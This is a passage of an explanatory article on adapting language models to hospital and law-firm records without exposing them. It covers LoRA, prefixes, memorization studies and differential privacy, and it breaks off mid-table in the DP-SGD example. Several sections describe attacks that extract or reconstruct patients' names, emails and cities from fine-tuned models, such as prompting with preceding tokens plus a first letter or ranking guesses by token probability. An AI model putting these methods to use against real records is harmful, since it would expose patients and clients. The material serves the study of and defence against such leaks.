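# Adapting instruction-tuned language models to medical and legal records without exposing the text

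## How a general model is adapted to private records, and who might see them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it, and software uses those probabilities to pick one token at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. They then train it on examples of requests and good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind that ChatGPT and Claude run on.

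Hospitals and law firms hold a great deal of text that no general model has been trained on, such as discharge notes, referral letters and memoranda of advice. Training a model further on this text can make it better at handling the institution's formats and abbreviations and at doing its routine writing. But the institution, here called the data holder, usually has a legal duty to keep the text from outsiders.

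The text can be exposed at two points. During training, the records or something computed from them may reach the provider (the company that owns or hosts the model) or a partner institution. After training, the model may reproduce passages from the records for its users. Most protective methods address only one of these risks. For example, a hospital can keep every note on its own servers and still end up with a model that reproduces them. Preventing the model from reproducing notes doesn't stop a provider's staff from reading them during training if they have access.

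### A hospital and a law firm

A hospital with 10,000 discharge notes, which physicians write when a patient goes home, might want a model that drafts such notes from the chart. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets the hospital use or disclose identifiable health information only with the patient's authorisation or for listed purposes such as treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations. A company that handles the information on the hospital's behalf must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to safeguards. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies.

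A law firm might want a model to draft advice in the manner of its past files. Its lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality that covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states follow in some form, forbids them to reveal this information unless the client gives informed consent, the representation itself implies permission, or a narrow exception applies. They must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. The narrower attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to produce, in court, confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, but voluntary disclosure to an outsider can forfeit it. Courts generally make an exception for outsiders whose help the lawyer needs, such as translators, so sending a file to a vendor does not automatically waive privilege, but the firm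 still takes a risk on the client's behalf.

The firm also screens some of its own lawyers off from matters in which they have a conflict of interest. A model trained on every file and open to every lawyer could give them information from those matters.

### Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of training on text from one field. The developer joins raw documents into long sequences and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each actual next token more probable. According to *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2020 that this brings systematic gains in specialised fields. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives MedFound as a medical example, whose developers combined biomedical literature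 with real clinical data.

*WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes the Chinese legal model LuWen, whose developers trained an existing model of 7 billion parameters (weights) on 200 GB of text, only a fifth of it legal. Using a large share of general text is common practice because a model trained only on legal text may lose abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many legal models mix the two kinds of text for this reason, and case documents are the most important type of legal text for this stage.

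Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a request and an answer, and it is the same procedure that makes a model follow instructions in the first place. The model receives both parts, but the training objective counts only the answer:

maximise Σ log p(answer token | request, earlier answer tokens)

For the hospital, the request might contain chart extracts and an instruction to write the discharge note, and the answer would be the note the physician signed. The choice of answer affects what the model learns. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) describes a clinical set of 168,574 training examples, built from public examination questions and containing no patient data. The set uses written explanations as answers rather than option letters alone, because a model trained only on the letters learns only to guess them.

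The amount of text a model needs depends on how improvement is measured. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, adapted eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to German medicine and tested each at 18 points during training. The models reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens when judged by pairwise preference between answers, compared with 3.5 billion when tested on multiple-choice questions about medical facts. Between those points, a model sounds like a physician but its knowledge has not caught up, which is a problem in a hospital.

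At roughly 1,500 tokens each, 10,000 discharge notes come to 15 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the smaller figure. The hospital should therefore not expect to teach a model medicine from its own notes. It can reasonably hope to teach a task and a house style, and supervised fine-tuning is the natural choice for that. Broad medical knowledge can come from public text, which raises no confidentiality problem.

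### LoRA and learned prefixes

Either kind of training can change every weight in the model, but doing so takes a lot of computing hardware. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes splitting each model across several processors for continued pretraining of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Most data holders will prefer a method that trains only a small addition to the model.

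The most common one is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model consists largely of matrices that multiply vectors. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W + BA

in place of W. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 of the original. Training adjusts only these. The price is that BA can express only changes of rank 16 or lower, and Ye, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Customization of Large Models*, caution that on highly complex tasks such economical methods may still fall short of full fine-tuning.

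In the examination-question case, which used a model of 596 million parameters, adaptation produced a 40 MB file and left the original model unchanged, and one pass through the data was feasible on a single consumer graphics card. A variant, QLoRA, stores the frozen model at 4 bits per weight, which reduces the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4 GB. Keeping the adaptation separate helps with confidentiality because everything learned from the records is in A and B, so the data holder knows exactly which file to guard or delete. The file's small size does not by itself protect the records.

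A learned prefix leaves the matrices alone and works through attention, the step in which the model gathers information from earlier positions in the text. Each token yields a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The query q of the current token meets the key kⱼ of each token up to that point, and the closer the match, the more the value vⱼ counts:

output = Σ s(q, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ s(q, kⱼ), where s(q, k) = exp(q·k / √d)

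and d is the length of the key vectors. The prefix contributes extra keys and values that belong to no word. They enter both sums as if they came from "virtual tokens" in front of the text. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained such vectors for every layer while the model stayed frozen. Prompt tuning is a lighter relative that trains vectors only at the input and lets the layers compute the keys and values. In both, the same vectors precede every input, unlike an embedding prefix, which stands in for one particular text.

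Since the prefix shares a denominator with the text, the result is a weighted average:

output = (1 − α) × (attention over the text) + α × (attention over the prefix)

where α is the prefix's share of the total match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this sharing for the method's poor showing on modern models. Suppose all keys matched equally well. A prefix of 20 vectors would then carry half the weight over a question of 20 tokens, and about 1% over a discharge note of 2,000.

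The test results fit that explanation. Li and Liang's prefix-tuning matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences with GPT-2, while training 0.1% of the parameters. On news summaries, using a different model and the same share of parameters, it scored 35.05 against 37.25 for full fine-tuning on a measure of overlap with a reference summary. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA consistently beat prefix-tuning on three more recent benchmarks with a similar number of trained parameters. When they moved the prefix out of the denominator it shared with the input, their version beat LoRA by an average of 8.1% across six settings with few training examples. Plain LoRA remains the safer default for long records.

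Prefixes do have an organisational advantage. Li and Liang pointed out that one frozen model can serve many users, each with a prefix trained only on that user's data, and can process their requests in one batch. The law firm could train one prefix per client and load it only for lawyers on that client's matters. Separate LoRA files would also keep the clients' data apart.

### Who sees what

A claim that a method "keeps the data private" means little unless it specifies what is hidden from whom. The three observers that matter here are the provider, the other institutions in a joint project, and the users of the finished model. Training and using the model produces five kinds of things they might see.

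| What there is to see | Provider | Other institutions | Users of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | If the data holder uploads training examples, or sends records as prompts | If the partners pool their records | If the system looks up records to answer a question |
| Embeddings (vectors that represent a text) | If the data holder sends vectors in place of text | If the partners share a searchable index of vectors | Normally not |
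| Model updates (changes computed from local records) | If the provider coordinates the training or carries out part of it | If a partner combines the updates, or all partners exchange them | Normally not |
| Weights, including LoRA files and learned prefixes | If the provider trains or hosts the adapted model | Usually, since each partner receives the joint model | If the data holder hands out the model file |
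| Outputs | If the provider hosts the model | If they use the joint model | Always |

*Exposure of private records, by observer and by artefact.*

Anyone who breaks into one of these parties' systems, or works there and misuses their access, sees what that party sees. The items in the lower rows contain no readable text, but they can still expose private information. Ye and colleagues warn that the updates hospitals exchange in joint training can reveal sensitive data. Embeddings carry a similar risk.

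Fine-tuning a model through its provider's online service is the simplest arrangement to set up, but it exposes the records the most. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026) describes a model that grades liver scarring in patients with fatty liver disease. The researchers turned each patient record in a Chinese training set into one chat-style example and fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. In the table's terms, the provider received the raw text, held the adapted weights and processed every later output. Contracts can restrict what a provider does with this material, but the procedure itself does not prevent the provider from reading it.

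### Training on the data holder's own machines

The obvious remedy is to do without the provider. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The hospital can copy one of these open-weight models to its own servers, train a LoRA file on its notes and run the result there. The provider's column of the table is then empty, and so is the next column, because no partners are involved. A more elaborate method is worth using only if its advantages over this baseline justify the added expense and effort.

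The finished model can still expose the records to anyone who can query it or copy its weights. Records can also leak from inside the institution. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy in healthcare language models, describes engineers who leave identifiers in intermediate tables and debugging logs, clinical staff who export records through informal channels, and administrators who misconfigure permissions and open storage to the wrong people. Ransomware groups target the same systems. A training project puts extra copies of the notes in these places, so the hospital needs to control the copies as strictly as the originals.

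In-house training is enough when three conditions hold: the model file never leaves the institution, its users already have the right to read the records it was trained on, and a model the institution can afford to run is good enough for the task. A drafting tool for physicians with full access to the discharge archive may qualify. A chatbot for patients or a model that the hospital gives to a clinic elsewhere does not. The firm-wide legal model fails the second condition because of the conflict screens, unless the firm keeps a separate addition for each client.

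As for the third condition, the best open-weight models are now months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to institutions that will not run Chinese models. Using a different index, the research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on 1 June, describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Both indices measure general ability, so the lag in drafting discharge notes may be smaller or larger.

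However, a hospital cannot run every open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. These take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and 1.4 TB even at 4 bits, far more than a single graphics card can hold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on one top gaming card, priced under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Specialised training makes up part of the difference. Doll and colleagues found that their larger adapted models closed more of the gap to the next size of general model, though the gain in preference per unit of computation fell about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest.

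So a data holder with modest hardware still has a reason to want a provider's model, at least for hard tasks, but it now has fewer opportunities to tune one. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and after 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which is due on 14 January 2027 for the version of GPT-4o in the liver study. By contrast, a hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep it running as long as it likes. Among other providers, Google Cloud documents supervised fine-tuning for its Gemini models.

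A hospital may also want to train on other institutions' records, which better hardware cannot replace. A set of 10,000 discharge notes from one hospital may include only a handful on any given rare disease, and it reflects that hospital's patients and writing habits. Ye and colleagues describe hospitals that want to adapt a model jointly on their clinical records while healthcare regulations prohibit them from sharing the data, and companies with private documents in a similar position.

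## What a fine-tuned model remembers of its training text

Even after in-house training, the finished model may reproduce parts of the notes for its users.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce content from its training data. Extraction is getting the model to output that content, either deliberately by an attacker or accidentally in ordinary use. A model may have memorized a passage even if no prompt has yet extracted it.

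The severity of an extraction depends on what the attacker had to supply. An attacker who already has most of a discharge note learns less by extracting the rest than someone who had none of it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between attackers who have the words that came just before the secret in the training text, those who have only the person's name, and those who make a generic request, such as for a list of phone numbers.

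Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the text and learns only that the institution trained on it. That can be damaging enough. If an HIV clinic trained the model, a patient's presence in the data gives away the diagnosis, and a memorandum in a law firm's training set can show whom the firm was advising. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *PrivAuditor*, describe several ways to make the decision. A common one computes

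score = average log p(token) under the tuned model − average log p(token) under a reference model

and guesses "member" when the score exceeds a threshold. The reference model never trained on the private records. Without it, the attacker would mistake ordinary sentences for training data, since any model finds them probable.

### Measuring a planted secret

Testers rarely know which real records a model has memorized, so they often plant invented ones, called canaries. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the usual score for them, called exposure. The tester picks a secret at random from a list of candidates, trains the model on a record that contains it, and then ranks all the candidates by the probability the model gives them:

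exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

Suppose a fictitious patient has a two-character locker code with 256 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is 8 − 0 = 8 bits. If it ranks the code 16th, the exposure is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a model with no memory of the code would on average rank it near the middle of the list, where exposure is about 1 bit, so a score of 1 is not a sign of memorization.

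Scores from different tests are not comparable unless the candidate lists are equally long. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), which studies small models for computer security teams, ranks each planted identifier against 100 variants, so the highest possible score is 6.7 bits. The maximum is 13.3 bits when the candidates are all 10,000 four-digit codes. Even if a secret ranks first, the model may not output it in normal use, because some quite different text may be more probable than any of the candidates.

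Whether a model memorizes a secret depends heavily on how the training examples present it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI planted four-digit codes in the answers of an email-rewriting task and varied whether the request also contained the code. When it did, the models learned to copy the code and could barely recall it once it was removed from the request, even after many repetitions in training. When the request did not contain the code, the models could produce the right answer only by memorizing it, and a few repetitions could be enough.

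This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the hospital should make sure every name, date and number in a signed discharge note also appears in the chart extracts that form the request. If the physician added a detail that isn't in the chart, training pushes the model to memorize it.

### Ten thousand inpatient records at Yale

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, measured memorization on real patient records with the identifiers left in. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models, the general Llama-3-Instruct and the medical Med-Llama-3, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Each request contained laboratory results and the history of the patient's illness, and the answer was a list of diagnoses. Fine-tuning raised the share of test patients for whom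 Llama-3-Instruct's top diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%.

The researchers then gave each model the opening of a training record and checked whether its continuation reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original. With openings of 50 tokens, the share of records that passed this check rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 2.3% for Llama-3-Instruct and 4.6% for Med-Llama-3. With openings of 500 tokens, it rose from 7.2% to 28.2% for Llama-3-Instruct and from 8.8% to 30.5% for Med-Llama-3. The models had not trained on these records before fine-tuning, so the starting values of 7.2% and 8.8% show how formulaic clinical text is.

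Across 10,000 outputs, the tuned Llama-3-Instruct reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Detection software flagged them, and reviewers confirmed each one against the patient's record. The identifiers were therefore genuine, but memorization explains an unknown share of them. The model may have copied an age from the opening text it was given, for example, and Li and colleagues don't report how many identifiers the untuned model produced.

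The researchers also read 200 outputs, chosen at random from those that overlapped noticeably with the original record. They found 30 standard identifiers that the software had missed and 98 other pieces of potentially sensitive information, including 19 mentions of substance use or similar history, 34 details about relatives, and 36 about laboratory findings or medication. A list of forbidden identifiers would not catch most of this. Because the sample included only outputs with noticeable overlap, the rate does not apply to all 10,000 outputs.

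Stopping training early limits memorization only partly, because Med-Llama-3 had already memorized a good deal by the time its diagnoses were most accurate. Its memorization had climbed by the third or fourth pass through the data, while its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised memorization from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse, so the hospital should avoid them.

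Not all of this is harmful. Li and colleagues divide memorization into three types:

- **Beneficial:** accurate recall of medical knowledge, such as drug information and clinical guidelines.
- **Uninformative:** repetition of boilerplate. Of 800 memorized passages that the researchers read from the medical model Meditron-7B, 192 were the same website disclaimer.
- **Harmful:** reproduction of patient information, or of quirks of a dataset such as the wrong options in an examination question.

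A single memorization rate mixes all three, so a hospital that wants to know its risk has to look at what the model reproduces.

Later training does not reliably remove what a model has memorized. In one study, researchers compared the passages that Meditron-7B, a model trained on clinical guidelines and medical literature, could reproduce before and after fine-tuning on examination questions. Up to 87% of the passages were common to both versions. This maximum was for public guidelines with 500-token openings, and the overlap was between 50% and 76% in the other settings reported. The researchers did not repeat this test with patient records, but their results give no reason to expect that further training on harmless text would remove them.

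### Names that appear only in the request

In the Yale task, the request contained names and dates, and the answer was only a list of diagnoses. Names that appear only in the request are not necessarily safe. The training objective counts only the answer, but the model uses the whole request to compute it, so the names still influence how training changes the weights.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this case at the Technical University of Munich in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Their main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries from the university hospital's orthopaedics department. The model had to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, and the researchers masked every identifier they had detected in the target plans. They also used 2,553 pathology reports, from which the model had to fill in fixed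 data fields, and a set of synthetic financial documents.

The study assumes an attacker who can only query the model but holds some of the training documents with the names removed. The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens that preceded a name and checked whether it continued with that name. In a stronger version they added the name's first letter. They counted matches strictly (the right name in the right place) and loosely (any name that occurs in the dataset). On the pathology reports the strict count was zero throughout. The discharge summaries gave these results in the stronger version:

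| Model | Right name in the right place, before → after fine-tuning | Any name in the dataset, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 → 91 | 9,638 → 11,754 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 → 57 | 9,112 → 13,920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 → 48 | 8,379 → 7,564 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 → 21 | 4,885 → 7,143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 → 24 | 2,338 → 5,925 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 70 | 8,934 → 6,292 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 → 47 | 10,633 → 11,650 |

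*Names matched in the Munich discharge summaries. "1B" means 1 billion parameters.*

The "before" figures come from models that had not trained on the hospital's private letters, yet their output matched thousands of names. A model that writes plausible German medical letters will produce common surnames, and some of them will be in the files. It can also repeat a name from earlier in the same letter. Larger models do this better, which is why the strict count before fine-tuning grows with size in both the Llama and Gemma families. In the three largest models, fine-tuning lowered the strict count. The table therefore does not show that larger models leak more of what they learn from the letters.

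Even the increase from 25 to 91 matches is less meaningful than it looks. The number of different names stayed at 15, and when the researchers repeated the training from four other random starting points, they got 29, 36, 36 and 36 matches.

The paper also reports that other prompt wordings bring out far more names, and concludes that the standard test gives a lower bound on memorization. With the most productive wording, and without the first letter, the tuned 1B model matched 46,186 names. But the untuned model matched 45,637 with the same wording, so nearly all of these matches must be guesses or copies.

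Szep and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a name occurs in the letters and how often the model outputs it, with frequency explaining less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237). The model output names from letterheads, which are among the most frequent, only when trained with a learning rate ten times higher. They hypothesize that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more. A hospital therefore can't assume that a patient who appears once is safe, or that removing the most frequent names solves the problem.

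### What a proper baseline is

To show that a model memorized a record, researchers need to know what it would have output without that record. The cleanest way to find out is to compare two models whose training differs only in that record. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, by Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, makes this comparison for medical image models, scoring each planted image in a model trained with it and in one trained without it. The paper reports memorization in every combination of model and dataset, though the rarest class of image was not the most memorized.

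Training a second model for every record takes a lot of computation, so many studies use the untuned model as the baseline. This can overstate or understate how much the fine-tuned model memorized. Fine-tuning teaches a model which names are common at a particular clinic, so it may guess better even about patients who weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning can also suppress guesses. The 1B model in Munich produced 775 correct postcodes before fine-tuning and only 30 afterwards. A practical improvement is to hold back some real records from training and run the same test on them.

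A model can sometimes complete private details correctly by drawing on the prompt instead of remembering its training text. When Luo and colleagues tested general models on text from their original training, the email addresses that the models completed correctly overlapped with the prompt by about 90% on average, compared with 50% for the ones they missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number. Once the researchers excluded such prompts, success fell to nearly zero across 32 languages. These models were trained on enormous general datasets, so the result may not hold for a model fine-tuned on several passes through a small private dataset.

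### Reconstructing one person's details

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) uses invented people to avoid names that a model might already know. Furukawa and Oprea assigned medical and legal questions from Reddit to these people, then had a language model extend each exchange with tasks that involve personal details, such as drafting a court filing or an email to a doctor. The invented details appear in the target answers, so training teaches the model to output them. Each person appears in about 2.6 conversations on average.

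The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on this material. The attacker always knows the target's name and can query the model and see its token probabilities. In the weakest setting, the attacker knows nothing else about the target. In the strongest, the attacker also has the training record with the personal details removed. The attack ranks possible answers and discounts those to which the model would assign a high probability for anyone, such as a large city. It succeeds if the correct answer is in the top 50.

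| Detail sought | What the attacker has | Untuned model | Tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Name only | 7.9% | 15.9% | 8.0 |
| Email address | Redacted record | 9.0% | 20.8% | 11.8 |
| City | Name only | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 |
| City | Redacted record | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 |
| Date of birth | Name only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Date of birth | Redacted record | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.6 |

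*Share of attempts with the correct answer among the top 50 guesses, medical data (Furukawa and Oprea).*

A list of 50 guesses is of limited use to someone who can't check them, but an attacker can often narrow down an address with a little outside information, and the correct answer sometimes ranks much higher than 50th. Given the redacted record, the fine-tuned model ranked the correct email address among its top five guesses in 7.4% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the untuned model. Fine-tuning can account for the difference between these rates. Dates of birth remained hard to recover.

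The attacker had similar success with email addresses on the legal data, where fine-tuning raised the success rate from 6.1% to 14.9% when the attacker had only the name. The models named the right city more often than on the medical data, but fine-tuning generally added less, because a few cities dominate the legal data and the model guesses them even without fine-tuning.

Here leakage did generally grow with model size. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning changed the top-five rate for email addresses by −0.6 points in a model with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 points at 7 billion and +13.8 points at 14 billion. The results may differ from Munich's because the task required these models to produce the personal details in their answers. As in Munich, details that occurred more often did not consistently leak more, although no detail occurred as many as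 ten times.

Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash, a closed model that its provider hosts. Given only a person's name, their attack found that person's email address in 13.2% of attempts, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning. The attack used the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which the provider's service returned. A data holder that gives users only the finished text would make this attack harder, but the model would still hold what it has stored.

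### Unlearning and preference training

A data holder that finds a leak can retrain the model without the affected records, which is the thorough solution but requires another full training run. Two other repairs adjust the finished model and need less computation. Unlearning trains the model to give less probability to chosen content. Szep and colleagues used a version in which the model learns to match its own earlier predictions, except that it gives the unwanted name a lower probability. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and rewards it for favouring one of each pair, here the text with the identifiers masked. Both repairs require the data holder to locate the sensitive passages first.

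The Munich comparison set these repairs against two methods that act during fine-tuning. One is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, and the other mixes the unlearning step into ordinary training. The last of these failed on the discharge summaries: strict matches rose to 6,841. For the rest, the researchers repeated the training of Llama 3.2 1B several times:

| Method | Task score | Right name in the right place | Any name in the dataset |
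|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (one run) | 0.523 | 25 | 9,638 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 9,835 |
| DP-SGD | 0.701 | 27 | 7,013 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29 | 10,066 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31 | 6,930 |

*Average results on the discharge summaries, with the name's first letter given (Szep and colleagues).*

Fine-tuning raised direct memorization from 25 to 46, and DP-SGD brought it back down to 27, removing nearly all of the increase. The other two methods removed most of it. The researchers conclude that even the best method removes only about 40% of direct memorization, but they calculate that from the full 46 without subtracting the untuned model's 25. The numbers are small and vary a lot between runs, so they do not establish a ranking of the three methods.

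The researchers applied unlearning to one set of names and tested the model on others, so the experiment measures whether the effect spreads, but not how well unlearning works on the names a hospital selects.

The results were different for Llama 3.1 8B. Preference training cut strict matches from 48 to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. DP-SGD left 50 matches and unlearning left 51. Preference training therefore took the count far below the 83 matches that the untuned model produced by guessing. The model probably learned not to write names at all in this situation. That is useful in a deployed system, but it does not show that the weights no longer hold the information.

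Some evidence suggests that the avoidance depends on the wording of the prompt. The researchers varied the wording for only one run of the 1B model. In that run, preference training reduced loose matches from 11,754 to 6,298 with the standard test, but only from 49,315 to 48,392 with the wording that produced the most matches. This shows that a repair can look effective under one prompt and do almost nothing under another. It doesn't prove that patients' names survived the repair, because most of those matches are guesses.

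### Why passing an extraction test is weak evidence

An extraction test shows only what one method can find, and a better method may find more. In the same training run, the tuned 1B model in Munich gave one right name in the right place when it wasn't given the name's first letter, and 91 when it was. Furukawa and Oprea used both a standard sampling method and their own search to attack the same tuned model. Starting from the name alone, the standard method found 4.0% of the email addresses in the medical data and their search found 15.9%, so a hospital that had tested only with the standard method would have underestimated the leak by a factor of about four.

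Tests that use planted secrets can also miss memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes appearing twice in the training data seemed safe when every planted code appeared twice. The measured exposure of those codes rose well above the baseline when the data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times. Codes seen late in training could show more memorization than codes seen earlier and far more often. The researchers recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another, and varying the timing and set of planted records.

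The Yale figures come from having the model simply continue training records, and Li and colleagues did not attempt a worst-case attack. A hospital should still run such tests, because a failure is a good reason not to release a model. However, the tests cannot establish an upper limit on what someone with more knowledge or a better search could recover. That limit has to come from the training procedure, and differential privacy is the main way to obtain one.

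## Differential privacy during fine-tuning

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. When a hospital trains a model under this limit, it bounds what outsiders can learn about any single note from the finished model, whatever attack they use. Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

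Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a note the other lacks. Training involves chance, so a training procedure M can turn either set into many different models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every collection S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure. It should be far below one divided by the number of notes, because a procedure that published each note with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 notes and δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, that procedure would publish at least one note about 10% of the time. The usual training algorithm does not fail in this way.

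Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain patient's note was in the training set. The definition becomes

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

Suppose δ is close to zero and the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. At ε = 1, e^ε is 2.72, so the attacker has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting a note that was in the training data. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the same bound is far above 100% and provides no protection. Applying the definition to the opposite conclusion, that the note was absent, gives a bound of 1 − 0.99/2,981, or 99.97%.

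| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.953 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

*Worst-case success of membership inference against one record, with δ near zero.*

AUC, the usual summary score for these attacks, is the probability that the attacker rates a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random record from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the highest AUC possible under DP is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

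These caps hold even against an attacker who knows every other note in the training set. Real attackers know less, so a model trained at ε = 8 may resist them well, but the mathematics no longer guarantees that it will.

A large ε still gives some protection against extraction. If a secret appears in one note and has N equally likely values, an attacker recovers it with probability at most e^ε/N + δ. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 30% for a random four-digit code and about one in 100,000 for a random ten-digit number, where nearly all of it comes from δ.

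### Central, local and metric DP

DP has three main forms, and their ε values cannot be compared with one another. In central DP, the data holder collects the unaltered records and adds noise during the computation. In local DP, each contributor adds noise to their own record before sending it, so the recipient never has the original. Local DP usually needs much more noise than central DP because the recipient must be unable to tell any two possible records apart. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies local DP to prompts.

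Metric DP relaxes the local form by replacing ε with ε × d, where d is the distance between two texts on a chosen scale. With ε = 1, the probabilities of two notes producing the same output can differ by a factor of up to 1.6 if the notes are at distance 0.5, and up to 22,000 at distance 10. An observer might be unable to tell type 1 from type 2 diabetes but easily tell diabetes from a broken leg. Methods that add noise to embeddings often rely on this form.

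DP fine-tuning is normally central, meaning that whoever runs the training can read the records. If a hospital uploads its records to a provider, DP does not protect them from that provider. The guarantee covers the finished model, so it limits what users, or anyone who copies the weights, can learn about individual records. It still holds after any later change to the model that doesn't use the private records, such as compressing it or tuning it further on public text.

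*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that differentially private fine-tuning gives more protection than many deployments need. Noise added during training defends against an attacker who has the weights, but most users see only outputs, and the extra protection leaves the data holder with a lower-quality model. The objection is reasonable for a model that stays on the hospital's server, but it does not apply if the hospital gives the model to a clinic elsewhere, because the clinic then has the weights.

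### One step of DP-SGD

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. A gradient lists how steeply the model's error rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch in which every note has the same small probability of appearing.
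2. Compute a separate gradient for each note. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

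Clipping keeps any one note from changing the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. One example is a model with two weights, trained on a batch of four notes with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.00 | (0.6, 0.8) |
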